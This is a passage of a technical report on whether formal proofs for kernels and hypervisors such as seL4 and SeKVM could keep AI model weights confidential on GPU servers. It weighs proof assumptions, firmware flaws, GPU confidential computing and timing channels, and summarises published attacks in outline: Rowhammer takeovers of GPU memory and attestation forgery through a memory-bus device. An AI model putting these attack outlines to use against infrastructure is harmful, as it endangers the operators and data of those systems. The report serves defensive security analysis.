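The release notes also contain evidence in favour of proofs, because work on the proofs exposed faults in code that people had used and tested. In one defect fixed in release 14, the kernel could undo a change that a program had made to a virtual machine's timer. Ryan Barry found it while working on the integrity proofs for 64-bit Arm, and Alison Felizzi found it independently. According to the seL4 Foundation, some of the faults fixed in release 16 turned up during the correctness proofs for the mixed-criticality version of seL4, which lets software of different importance share a processor.

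### The audit behind release 17

seL4 release 17, from autumn 2026, resulted from a deliberate search for faults outside the proofs. Its developers fixed problems in unverified configurations and, in verified configurations, audited the code that the proofs don't cover. The seL4 Foundation recommends upgrading because the release contains security-relevant changes, and it thanks Anthropic for reporting "a number of these issues".

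The announcement doesn't include the number of issues or separate the faults in assumed code from those in unverified configurations. It also leaves out whether an AI model found them, which seems likely because Anthropic was using an internal model to search server firmware for flaws at around the same time.

This audit shows how a proof can direct a search for faults, but not whether the verified code is free of them, because the auditors were examining other code. The seL4 Foundation's *Vulnerability disclosure policy* explains that verified software can still be vulnerable in unverified configurations and in the boot, assembly and cache code that the proofs assume to be correct. Both auditors and attackers can use that list to decide where to look. At the time of the 2013 proof, the assembly and boot code for Arm came to about 1,500 lines. A human or AI auditor can examine 1,500 lines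 far more thoroughly than the millions in Linux, where no proof shows which parts can be skipped.

### Invalid proofs and weak theorems

In an older study, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for faults in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, by reading their code and testing them. These are distributed systems, which run on several machines and have to keep their data consistent even if some of the machines fail.

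"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the file system. For instance, a proof might assume that every message arrives as sent, when the shim mishandles messages above a certain size. The other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers found no bugs in the verified implementations of the protocols, which are the hardest part of such systems to get right. They also built a tool to test the boundary between verified and unverified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

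The bugs in the tools are the only examples here of an invalid proof. IronFleet's build tool, for example, could report that a program had passed verification when the prover had crashed. This kind of fault is dangerous because it can hide any mistake in the code. The risk differs between systems. Isabelle, the proof assistant used for seL4, checks each step of a proof with a small core program, so a mistake elsewhere in Isabelle should not let a false theorem pass. The proofs for Komodo and the automatically verified kernels depend on the correctness of a solver much larger than that core.

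Theorems that cover less than people expect are more common. Page allocation in Hyperkernel, child numbers in CertiKOS and object deletion in seL4 could all leak information that the theorems of the time did not protect.

In all three cases the code met its proven specification, so checking the code against that specification would not have revealed the leaks. Researchers found them by writing down a stricter property and trying to prove it. For a weight server, a long record without bugs is therefore weak evidence of secrecy if the theorem covered only correctness.

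### A flaw in the firmware

All these proofs also assume that the machine starts in a correct state. On most servers, firmware built from the open-source project EDK II runs before any kernel or hypervisor.

On 22 October 2026, TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, disclosed a flaw in the code that lets a machine load its operating system over the network. It rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the faulty calculation dates from April 2008. Without a password, an attacker who can reach the machine while it is starting over the network can always crash it, and can run their own code before the operating system loads if they know its firmware build.

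When Google's researchers tried this in a laboratory, the machine started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot, which should accept only signed software, was still on.

A verified kernel can't defend against an attacker who controls the firmware, because the attacker acts before the kernel runs and could replace it with an altered copy. The theorem would still be true of the original kernel, but the server would be running the altered one. Attestation might not reveal the swap either, if it relied on measurements taken by the same firmware.

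The flaw would matter for a large fleet of weight servers, because companies routinely start machines over the network when they set up or reinstall many at once. A server that always starts from its own disk would not be exposed to it.

Researchers had disclosed nine other flaws in the same package in January 2024, and The Hacker News reports that it had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023. Both were good reasons to examine the code, yet the flaw remained until Google's firmware team found it in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. An internal Anthropic model found it independently in early September, working from the code alone. EDK II already includes the fix, but each manufacturer has to build it into the firmware for each of its machines, which Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns could take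 months.

### Two readings of the record

One reading is that verification works, because the faults in both seL4 and the distributed systems keep turning up just outside the verified code.

Both of the faults known to affect verified configurations of seL4 were in its assembly and boot code, and a rough calculation suggests that this isn't just luck. That code made up about 15% of seL4 in 2013, so if faults were spread evenly, the chance of both falling there would be 0.15², or about 2%. However, code that controls caches and registers is unusually easy to get wrong, and people were looking there because release 16 was meant to check the assumptions. The evidence is therefore weaker than 2% suggests, though it still points the same way.

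The other reading is that attackers will target whatever the proof doesn't cover. They need only one way in, and the EDK II flaw would have given them one on many servers, regardless of the kernel. AI makes this worse for defenders in the short run, because a model that can find an 18-year-old flaw for Google can also find one for an attacker, and firmware updates are slow.

Both readings are right, and how much each one matters depends on how much of the machine lies outside the proof. On a small device with a single core and simple peripherals, the unverified part may be small enough to audit line by line. On a GPU server, it also includes the firmware, a multicore kernel or hypervisor, the drivers and the GPU itself. A proof of the kernel would still remove one large target and give auditors less to read, but most of an attacker's options would remain.

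The public record of faults is incomplete. seL4 is the only kernel among these systems with a long public history of fixes. CertiKOS, Komodo and Hyperkernel were research prototypes, so the lack of reported attacks on them is weak evidence that they are secure. Even seL4 runs on far fewer machines than Linux and probably attracts far fewer attackers. Developers, users and auditors reported the faults listed in seL4's release notes, but a state-backed team would keep its discoveries secret.

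The notes also can't show how often information leaks through timing or shared caches. The proofs don't cover such leaks, so finding one would not contradict them, and none of the fixes from 2024 to 2026 addresses one. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine may provide a better test because it protects commercial workloads that people have strong reasons to attack, but it has been on sale only since June 2026.

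## What does a GPU do that the proofs leave out?

A GPU is a second computer inside the server, with its own memory, page tables, processors and firmware, and plaintext weights spend nearly all their time there. The proofs for kernels and hypervisors cover at most which parts of main memory a GPU can reach, and nothing that happens inside the GPU. NVIDIA offers a confidential computing mode that protects a GPU's memory from a hostile host, but the mode relies on closed firmware, and no published proof shows that this firmware preserves confidentiality.

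### A second computer

A program on the host controls the GPU through two pieces of software. The CUDA user-mode driver, a library inside the program, starts copies and computations. The kernel driver, which runs in the operating system, allocates GPU memory and sets up the page tables that keep one program's GPU memory separate from another's. It also sends commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that manages the rest of the GPU. According to RISC-V International's *How NVIDIA Shipped One Billion RISC-V Cores In 2024* (2025), each NVIDIA chipset contains 10 to 40 control processors, and the GSP has full access to everything in the GPU.

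A proof of the GPU's driver and firmware would have a lot to cover. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, lists 1,588 types of command for the interface between the kernel driver and the GSP. By comparison, Hyperkernel has 50 handlers in all, and Komodo has 19 calls. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but the user-mode driver and the firmware are closed, so outsiders can't count their lines of code.

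The H100 GPUs that Gu and colleagues tested have 80 gigabytes of memory each. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) used a server with eight newer B300 GPUs of 288 gigabytes each, or 2.3 terabytes in total, which is enough for the weights of a very large model.

| Component | What it does with plaintext weights | Can outsiders read its code? |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | Decides which GPU memory holds them and which programs can reach it | Yes |
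| CUDA user-mode driver | Starts the copy to the GPU, and encrypts the weights first in confidential mode | No |
| GSP firmware | Manages the GPU and can access all its memory | No |
| Copy engines | Move the weights into GPU memory | No, they are hardware |
| Compute kernels | Read the weights and calculate with them | Depends on the library |
| Links between GPUs | Carry partial results, and can carry weights | No, they are hardware |

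When a request arrives, the weights are already in GPU memory. The serving program copies the request's tokens to the GPU and launches compute kernels, the small programs that do the model's arithmetic. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, wrote a test program that imitates a 36-layer model. It launched about 181 kernels for each step, which produces one token per request.

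If the model is spread over several GPUs, they exchange partial results over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. One GPU can also use this link to copy another's memory, including the weights.

At the end of each step, a copy engine returns the chosen tokens to the host, about 512 bytes in one of Yin and Wang's configurations. Only software limits the transfer to this size. Outside confidential mode, a B300 sent data to the host at about 57 gigabytes a second. At that rate, a compromised driver could copy out the GPU's whole memory in about five seconds.

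### What the IOMMU doesn't check

In most of the proofs, the state of the machine consists of the CPU's registers and main memory. This leaves out the GPU's memory, which holds 288 gigabytes, just as the model of the one-bit server left out the status register. Suppose the Weights domain copies its weights to page 5 of the GPU's memory and then exits. The driver gives page 5 to the Network domain without clearing it, and the Network domain reads the weights. A model without GPU memory doesn't include the copy on page 5, so the theorem doesn't protect it.

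An IOMMU would not prevent this. *Glider* (2014), a research design for GPU drivers, points out that a device's accesses to its own memory don't go through the IOMMU. A separate memory management unit inside the GPU controls which pages each program can read, using page tables that are also in GPU memory.

Main memory and GPU memory are less separate on some newer machines. A talk at KVM Forum (2025) describes NVIDIA's Grace Blackwell, in which the CPU and GPU can share one virtual address space. A proof for such a machine would probably have to treat the GPU as hardware that reads the CPU's page tables.

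*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated an attack on the GPU's own isolation that did not involve the IOMMU. The attack used Rowhammer bit flips to change a page-table entry in GPU memory. An ordinary GPU program could then read and write all of that memory, including another program's language-model weights.

They then attacked the host with the IOMMU switched on. The GPU must be able to write to some of the driver's memory, and the driver trusted the data there. By changing that data, they took over the Linux kernel, although the GPU never wrote to an address that the IOMMU blocked. On SeKVM, the proof should confine this kind of damage to the virtual machine that owns the GPU, but on a weight server that virtual machine holds the weights.

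### NVIDIA's advice on Rowhammer

After researchers first demonstrated Rowhammer on a GPU in 2025, NVIDIA advised customers to turn on error-correcting memory, as TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reports. This memory stores extra check bits that let the GPU correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. The GPUBreach team assumed error correction was off, which was the default at two cloud providers they looked at. They reported their attack to NVIDIA in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its advisory.

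The advice soon proved inadequate. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused up to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, about 500 times as many as the best earlier attack. Some blocks then contained two or three flips. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 GPU about once an hour on average and showed that an ordinary program could still gain full control. They informed NVIDIA in April 2026. NVIDIA published new guidance in August, according to a notice from OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium.

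Both teams attacked workstation GPUs that use GDDR6 memory. The largest models run on GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the GPU. GPUBreach reports no known demonstration of a Rowhammer attack on HBM in these GPUs, but it notes that NVIDIA's notice lists Hopper and Blackwell among the generations that may be affected. So there is no direct evidence that someone could steal weights from an H100 or a B300 in this way. However, a proof about a GPU's page tables would have to assume that memory changes only when something writes to it, and Rowhammer breaks that assumption in main memory.

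### How confidential mode works

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing for GPUs with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It requires a confidential virtual machine on the CPU, protected by Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The threat model covers an attacker who can control the host's operating system and hypervisor, and can observe or alter the traffic between CPU and GPU. It excludes attacks on availability and sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

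Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process for the H100:

1. **Boot.** The GPU's control processors accept only signed firmware.
2. **Keys.** The kernel driver, which runs inside the virtual machine, agrees on a master secret with the GSP. Both sides derive 44 keys from it for different channels.
3. **Firewall.** The GPU blocks the host's access to a protected region that takes up most of its memory, and to most of its control registers.
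4. **Attestation.** The GPU signs a report on its firmware and configuration with a key derived from a secret that NVIDIA put into the chip. The virtual machine compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes.
5. **Transfers.** The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine therefore encrypts the weights and puts them in a shared buffer, and a copy engine fetches them and decrypts them into the protected region.

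Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the GPU's whole register space from the host, about 4.2 million positions. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of positions returned a non-zero value, compared with 0.02% (1,042 positions) with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do, so the researchers could not tell whether those 1,042 matter, and they asked the company to explain them.

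In the single-GPU confidential mode described in NVIDIA's release notes, each GPU belongs to one confidential virtual machine, so another customer can't run programs on the GPU that holds the weights. NVIDIA also disables precise timing events and profiling tools in confidential mode to limit side channels, but Asad and Grunseid could still use one of the GPU's timer registers as a clock for their measurements. They found that serving a model in confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 3% with a good configuration, so speed is no longer a strong reason to leave the mode off.

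### Whether the GPU's memory is encrypted

Published accounts disagree about whether GPUs encrypt the weights in their memory. The H100 does not. Its firewall keeps the host out of the protected region, but the weights are stored there in plaintext.

For the newer Blackwell generation, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA added memory encryption, and Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory. Neither study tested this. The first study had no access to a Blackwell GPU in confidential mode, and Asad and Grunseid left security out of theirs. Yin and Wang say that a firewall protects the memory and that it is not encrypted. As support, they report that a long series of matrix multiplications on a B300, a Blackwell GPU, ran at the same speed with confidential mode on and off, to within about 0.1%.

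That measurement is consistent with unencrypted memory, but fast encryption hardware might produce the same result. Until NVIDIA documents whether the memory is encrypted, it seems safer to assume it isn't. The difference matters only for someone who can get at the memory inside the package. Software running on the GPU with the right permissions would read plaintext either way.

### Several GPUs

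The H100 doesn't encrypt traffic over NVLink. To use several H100s confidentially, a customer has to take a whole group of connected GPUs, so that no one else shares the links. Blackwell encrypts NVLink, and a provider can divide eight GPUs into groups of one, two, four or eight for different customers. Yin and Wang ran two confidential virtual machines side by side with two GPUs each, and each machine could detect only its own pair.

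They also describe a gap in the attestation. A program called Fabric Manager runs on the host and configures the switches that connect the GPUs. The customer can verify the GPUs and the virtual machine, but not Fabric Manager or the routes it has set. Encryption should make misdirected traffic unreadable, but the customer has to trust the host to route traffic correctly.

### What the owner of the weights has to trust

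Komodo removed the operating system from the trusted computing base, but a confidential virtual machine brings one back, because the guest's Linux kernel and NVIDIA's drivers handle the keys and the plaintext. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine has in effect defeated the GPU's protection. The trusted computing base also includes the CPU's firmware, the GPU's hardware and firmware, and the NVIDIA services that supply certificates and reference values.

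A planned feature called Trusted I/O would let an attested GPU read a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly, with the IOMMU restricting each device to the machine it belongs to. This would remove the encrypted buffers, but the software that configures the IOMMU would then matter for confidential virtual machines too. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's driver release 590 did not yet support Trusted I/O on Hopper or Blackwell.

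### Leaks around the encryption

Gu and colleagues also examined six data paths between the virtual machine and the GPU. In most cases the contents were encrypted, but information about them was not. The host could read the headers of messages between the kernel driver and the GSP. It could also alter some of them, which might let it make the GPU repeat or skip a command. The duration of some transfers revealed their size. When the driver sent the GPU a command to wipe memory, the host could see the command and tamper with the completion signal.

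None of these faults exposes weights directly. For a weight server, they would mostly reveal the model's size and how busy it is. But they would make a strict noninterference proof fail if the host is the observer and the policy doesn't permit releasing that information. Komodo's theorem, for instance, requires all ordinary memory to be identical in two runs that differ only in a secret, and these headers are in ordinary memory.

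The researchers could say least about the path that carries the weights. The CUDA user-mode driver controls that path, and the driver's code is closed, so they marked the path's confidentiality and integrity as unknown and offered "reasoned speculation" about how it works. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA. Newer drivers have separate keys for the wiping commands, though one of those keys was still unused when the researchers looked.

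### A forged attestation

A more serious attack targets the CPU. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail*, published in October 2025, describes a device placed on a server's memory bus to observe encrypted data on its way to memory. According to SC Media, the device uses cheap off-the-shelf parts. The encryption on Intel and AMD processors is deterministic, so the same data can produce the same encrypted value again. The researchers used such patterns to recover secret keys, including those that sign attestations.

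GPU attestation depends on the confidential virtual machine, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks GPU attestation. Someone with a stolen signing key could make an unprotected machine look like a confidential one. If the owner of the weights sent that machine the decryption key, the attacker would get the weights without attacking a GPU. If the owner accepts attestations from any genuine processor, the attacker may not need to enter the owner's data centre.

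Intel (2025) replied that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD plans to release a fix. A verified monitor would not help, because the theorems for Komodo and for Arm's firmware assume that the hardware protects memory and keys.

### Formal work on GPU isolation

Gu and colleagues summarise several systems that academic researchers built to protect computations on GPUs before NVIDIA's product. Graviton changed the part of the GPU that processes commands, but its developers could only emulate the change. HIX changed the connection between CPU and GPU but did not protect against hardware attacks on GPU memory. SAGE used an SGX enclave to check what a GPU was running. These systems are designed to provide isolation, but they do not include proofs of it.

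Honeycomb comes closest to verification. It analyses a GPU program's code when the program is loaded, before it can run. Such an analysis can show that every memory access stays within the region assigned to the program, which would rule out many attacks by one GPU program on another. This is memory isolation, like the property proved for Hyperkernel. It does not cover what a program can learn from timing or from data that an earlier program left behind.

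### NVIDIA's verified firmware

NVIDIA has itself used formal methods on firmware since 2018. It writes some components in SPARK, a subset of the Ada programming language designed for proof. Programmers state what each procedure requires and guarantees, and a tool tries to prove that the code complies. *Adoption of SPARK Ushers in a New Era in Security-Critical Software Development*, a case study by AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, lists several uses:

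- checking the authenticity and integrity of the GPU's firmware image
- parts of the boot ROM, the first code that runs on a chip, and of a secure monitor
- some components of an isolation kernel for an embedded operating system

The last of these is the most relevant. The control processors inside NVIDIA's GPUs run a separation kernel, which is the same type of software as seL4, a very small hypervisor that divides a processor's software into partitions. On the GSP, it separates the parts of the software that serve different virtual machines. Security Point Break's *Resilience and Secure by Design Are Replacing Patch and Pray* (2025) reports that NVIDIA wrote its separation kernel in SPARK. The case study mentions only verified components of an isolation kernel, which may or may not be the same kernel.

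NVIDIA has proved weaker properties, however. It usually tries to prove that code has no run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array or exceeding the range of a number. For some components, it also proves that the code meets its specification. An NVIDIA manager quoted in the case study estimates that about 70% of common vulnerabilities can't occur in SPARK code.

Neither property guarantees noninterference. The one-bit server with the forgotten status register has no run-time errors but still leaks its secret. Firmware that copied one customer's weights into another customer's buffer could also be free of run-time errors, if both addresses were valid. A correctness proof would rule out that mistake only if the specification forbade it, and NVIDIA has published neither the specifications nor the proofs.

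The proofs also cover only the SPARK code. AdaCore's *Proving Safety at Scale* (2025) explains that when SPARK code calls a procedure written in C or assembly, the tool proves that the call is allowed, but NVIDIA's engineers have to test whether the result is right. The proofs rely on assumptions about the hardware as well. AdaCore's *When the RISC-V ISA is the Weakest Link* (2021) reports that when NVIDIA's security researchers attacked firmware written in SPARK, the vulnerability they found was in the RISC-V instruction set, which defines the processor instructions the firmware relied on.

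No verified GPU driver is publicly known, nor is any noninterference proof for a commercial GPU. A noninterference proof would need a model that includes the GPU's memory, page tables and caches, and whatever its arithmetic units retain between programs. Each command to the GSP and each kernel launch would be an action, and the proof would have to show that every action meets the unwinding conditions. To write such a model, researchers outside NVIDIA would have to guess at much of the firmware and hardware, and they could not show that they had guessed right.

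## Which proof assumptions hold on a server with plaintext weights on GPUs?

The confidentiality proofs for small kernels and hypervisors rest on up to ten main assumptions. On a weight server, one of them holds and seven would hold with extra work. The assumptions that the machine has a single core and that nothing leaks through timing both fail, meaning that no practical server could satisfy them and a proof would have to do without them. Nobody has published such verdicts for a weight server, so these are inferences from the proofs' stated assumptions and from how GPU servers work.

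### One design and its theorem

The verdicts depend on the design, so take a single host that runs one model on several GPUs. A small verified monitor has full control of the CPU and divides everything else into three domains:

- **Weights:** the GPUs, their driver, the serving program, the Linux system they run on, and the plaintext weights.
- **Gate:** a small program that passes tokens out at a limited rate.
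- **Network:** the network card, the disks, their drivers and the software that handles customers' connections.

The policy is Network ⇝ Weights ⇝ Gate ⇝ Network. Requests go straight to the Weights domain, but answers have to pass through the Gate. The disks can belong to the Network domain because they hold only encrypted weights. The monitor also controls the IOMMU, which lets the GPUs reach only the Weights domain's part of main memory.

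The theorem one would want compares two copies of this server that hold different weights and receive the same packets. Let G(s, n) list every message that the Gate passes to the Network in the first n steps from state s, with the step at which it does so. For every n and all reachable states s and t at the same point in the schedule:

if view(Network, s) = view(Network, t) and G(s, n) = G(t, n), then view(Network, s′) = view(Network, t′)

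Here s′ and t′ are the states after n steps. In other words, the weights affect what the Network can observe only through the Gate's messages.

Nobody has proved this theorem for any system. The nonleakage theorem for seL4 is weaker, because it guarantees nothing about the Network once information could have passed from the Weights domain through the Gate. But the stronger statement would follow from the unwinding conditions, given a fixed schedule and a proof about the Gate. The fixed schedule ensures that the same domain acts in both copies. If the Weights domain acts, the Network's view doesn't change. If the Network acts, equal views stay equal. For them to stay equal when the Gate acts, the proof about the Gate would have to show that it affects the Network only through its messages.

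### Configuration, schedule and interrupts

The assumption of a fixed configuration and schedule holds. A weight server does the same job for long periods, and its owner can restart it to load another model. Murray and colleagues note that permanent channels between domains are common in separation kernels. Nickel's proofs also require a policy that doesn't change while the system runs, which suits a server with three permanent domains.

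A fixed schedule adds delay, however. If the three domains take turns of one millisecond on one core, each waits two milliseconds for its next turn. Customers wouldn't notice, but the GPUs could sit idle while the Weights domain waits to launch more work. Giving each domain its own cores would avoid this but would require a multicore proof.

Meeting the assumption about interrupts would take extra work. seL4's proof requires every interrupt except the timer's to stay off, so drivers must poll their devices, as fast network software often does. NVIDIA's Linux driver relies on interrupts, so someone would have to adapt it or add a program to the Weights domain that polls the GPU and imitates interrupts for Linux. The monitor would also have to stop devices from triggering interrupts. Modern devices trigger them by writing to special memory addresses, and an IOMMU can block those writes if the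 monitor configures it correctly.

### Devices and cores

seL4's proof assumes that devices using DMA are absent or behave properly. Nobody can show that a GPU with closed firmware behaves properly, but an IOMMU can limit the damage from a misbehaving GPU to the memory of its own domain. SeKVM has a proof for the code that controls the IOMMU, but only on Arm. The DMA assumption would hold if there were a similar proof for the server's own IOMMU and the monitor also closed two other routes.

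One route runs directly between devices. PCIe, the standard connection for GPUs and network cards, lets one device read another's memory. AI clusters use this so that network cards can fetch data from GPUs without going through main memory. If both devices are attached to the same PCIe switch, the request may not reach the IOMMU. The monitor would have to configure the switches to send all such requests through the IOMMU.

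The other route is the management controller, a small computer that monitors a server's temperature and power and often has its own network port. A GPU's power use depends on its work, so malicious code could signal by changing the controller's readings. seL4's proof assumes that domains don't communicate through devices outside the model. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues list examples of such channels, including how often a program uses a device and the bill for a service. The owner would have to disconnect the controller from the network or hide the GPU's readings from it.

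The single-core assumption does not hold, because server processors have dozens of cores and software that feeds several GPUs needs many of them. The owner could turn off all but one core, but that would waste much of the GPUs' capacity.

A proof can do without this assumption, as SeKVM's does. *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses a more detailed model of the hardware for the layers of code that control it and a simpler one for the layers above. The approach also works outside hypervisors. *VeriSMo* (2024) presents a verified security module that runs inside a confidential virtual machine and trusts neither the hypervisor nor the guest's operating system. Its proof had to account for two kinds of concurrency, because several processors can call the module at once and the hypervisor can act at the same time.

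### Boot, hardware and compiler

Ensuring that the server boots correctly takes extra work. The kernel's start-up code is the easier part, since the seL4 Foundation reports that seL4's developers once proved an earlier version of its boot code correct down to a precise, executable specification. The firmware that runs before the start-up code is much larger. An owner could remove the firmware components the server doesn't use, boot from a local disk rather than over the network, and have a separate chip measure the firmware before it runs.

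The hardware assumption doesn't require the GPU to be correct, which makes it easier to meet. The theorem treats everything in the Weights domain as a possible attacker, so a faulty or malicious GPU can't invalidate it. The CPU, main memory, the IOMMU and the PCIe switches do have to work correctly. Meeting the assumption also requires testing the memory for Rowhammer and checking that the formal model includes every register through which domains could communicate. If the processor is a commercial one whose design is secret, these checks give confidence that the assumption holds but can't prove it.

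Murray and colleagues designed their threat model for a "physically secured" machine. A company can come close to meeting this condition by keeping its weight servers in a guarded building with tamper protection, but if it rents servers, it has to trust the provider, because a physical attack like TEE.fail can defeat attestation.

The compiler is a smaller concern. On 32-bit Arm and RISC-V, automatic tools already prove that seL4's machine code matches its C code, and Serval checks a monitor's final binary directly. A weight server would need a similar check for its own processor, but only for the monitor and the Gate, because the effects of a compiler bug in Linux or the GPU driver stay inside the Weights domain.

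### Timing

The assumption that nothing leaks through timing fails. Functional proofs and most confidentiality proofs exclude time. Murray and colleagues argue that software cannot fully remove timing channels on modern commodity hardware and can at best reduce how much information they carry.

Reducing the rate helps a great deal for weights. Through a channel of 1,000 bits a second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak. But a 256-bit decryption key would take a quarter of a second, and an attacker who had it could decrypt the weights on the disks. It would therefore be safer to keep the key away from the unverified software, in a small domain of its own that decrypts the files and passes only the plaintext to the Weights domain.

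The code in that domain should be constant-time, meaning the key doesn't affect its branches, the memory addresses it uses or the inputs to instructions whose duration varies. This protects the key only if the processor leaks nothing else through timing. *Granite* (2026) describes a method for proving such a property of a processor's detailed design. The method requires access to that design, which only the manufacturer has for most server chips.

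An operating system can also provide time protection, which keeps one domain from affecting how fast another runs. Suppose code in the Weights domain reads certain addresses if a secret bit is 1. These reads push the Network's data out of a shared cache, so the Network's next reads take longer. To prevent this, the kernel gives each domain its own part of the large caches. When it switches domains, it clears the small caches inside each core and then waits to start the next domain at a fixed time, because the time needed for clearing could otherwise carry information.

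Most processors don't support all of this. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) reports that earlier tests of x86 and Arm machines found no way to clear many of the structures inside a core. Researchers in Sydney and Zürich now have a RISC-V research processor, Cheshire, with the missing functions.

The proof of time protection for seL4 is unfinished. *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by OSes* defined time protection in 2023 and proved it for a generic model of an operating system. The seL4 proof must also show that the kernel uses only memory addresses that belong to the right domain. The team first tracked those addresses as the kernel ran, which caused more than 685 breakages in existing proofs, according to *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026). The new method fixes the permitted addresses in advance, which Sison reports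 removed the main cause of the breakages. In September 2026, the team was still working on the proof for seL4's specification, under a policy that allows no communication between domains. It was also building one-way channels on Cheshire and planned to verify them later.

A weight server would need those one-way channels. When the Weights domain reads a request from a page it shares with the Network, the read can change the cache's contents, and the Network can detect the change by timing its own accesses to that page. Information then flows from the Weights domain to the Network without passing through the Gate, even though the Weights domain never writes to the page.

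One remedy is for the kernel to copy each message between separate pages. In Sison's summary of tests on seL4, this closed the channel but added 19% to 34% overhead per page. That overhead is high for bulk data but probably acceptable on a weight server, where most requests are short pieces of text.

Time protection would also be harder with several cores. Clearing a core's caches works when domains take turns on it, but domains on different cores run at the same time and compete for the same memory and PCIe connections. A domain could signal to another by slowing its transfers, and neither clearing nor dividing the caches would prevent this.

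### The Gate's own proof

A trustworthy release gate needs its own specification and proof. The timing of its messages can also leak information. If the Weights domain can choose which of 16 moments the Gate passes on a token, each token carries four bits beyond the roughly 17 in the token itself. A Gate that sends at fixed times, with a filler message if no token is ready, would remove those extra bits.

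A proof about the Gate also has to rely on what the kernel's system calls do. seL4's C code follows its abstract specification, but Sison points out that nobody has proved that this specification matches the reference manual's description of each call. For example, a program that calls `Recv` to wait for a message needs to know exactly what has changed when the call returns, even though other programs may have made any number of calls while it waited. Sison knows of no kernel project that has proved such a guarantee for a call that waits for another program, though proofs for some of seL4's calls are nearly complete.

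The Gate can mostly avoid this gap. In the seL4 version of the design, it already has to check for new results itself, because a notification from the Weights domain would weaken the policy. It could read one shared page and write to another, with hardly any system calls. Its proof would then depend mainly on the memory isolation that the kernel's proof provides.

Proofs for other software on seL4 are less advanced. In July 2026, Sison listed some proofs for the layers above the kernel as finished on RISC-V and others as in progress. The client programs were unverified, which the design allows because the Weights and Network domains can contain any software.

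### The assumptions compared

The table shows how each system deals with the ten assumptions. The CertiKOS column describes the 2016 proof.

| Assumption | seL4 | CertiKOS | Komodo | Nickel's systems | SeKVM | Weight server |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed configuration and schedule | Both assumed | Communication disabled | Not needed | Fixed policy | Devices fixed once a virtual machine boots | Holds |
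| No interrupts between domains | Only the timer's allowed | Not in the model | Untrusted system handles them | Off while the kernel runs | Untrusted host handles them | Holds with extra work: adapted drivers, blocked interrupt writes |
| Harmless DMA | Assumed | Assumed | Relies on a hardware filter | Assumed | Verified IOMMU control | Holds with extra work: verified IOMMU control, PCIe settings |
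| Single core | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Not needed | Fails |
| Correct boot | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Holds with extra work: smaller, measured firmware |
| Correct hardware | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Holds with extra work: tests of everything outside the GPU |
| No physical tampering | Assumed | Assumed | Optional, if hardware protects memory | Assumed | Assumed | Holds with extra work: guarded building, tamper protection |
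| Trusted compiler | Not needed on 32-bit Arm and RISC-V | Assembler only | Assembler and linker | Later stages of the compiler | Assumed | Holds with extra work: check of the binary |
| No timing channels | Outside the proof | Outside the proof | Outside the proof | Outside the proof | Outside the proof | Fails |
| Honest release gate | Outside the proof | No gate possible | Trusts the enclave | Outside the proof | Trusts the virtual machine | Holds with extra work: its own specification and proof |

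SeKVM comes closest to what the server needs, since its proof covers several cores and hostile devices. Its main drawbacks are that it runs only on Arm and that its theorem assumes each virtual machine won't reveal its own secrets. The Weights domain in this design would therefore need a policy that forces its output through the Gate, and SeKVM's proof doesn't provide one.

### Two places to draw the boundary

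The design so far puts the whole GPU inside the secret domain. The alternative is to extend the proof to cover the GPU's driver and firmware.

| | Whole GPU in the secret domain | Proof extends into driver and firmware |
|---|---|---|
| What it would prove | Nothing leaves the Weights domain except through the Gate | Programs on the same GPU also can't learn each other's secrets |
| Code to verify | Monitor and Gate | Monitor, Gate, GPU driver and GPU firmware |
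| What remains trusted | CPU, main memory, IOMMU, PCIe switches, boot | All of these, plus the GPU's hardware and memory |
| Who could do it | Anyone with documentation for the host hardware | NVIDIA, or a partner with access to its firmware |

Keeping the whole GPU inside the boundary takes far less work than extending the proof to the driver and firmware, and it protects against more kinds of GPU fault. GPUBreach used Rowhammer to take over the GPU and then the driver. An attacker who did this could read all the weights, but would still be inside the Weights domain and could send data out only through the Gate. A proof that covered the driver and firmware would be more vulnerable to this attack, because it would have to assume that GPU memory keeps its contents.

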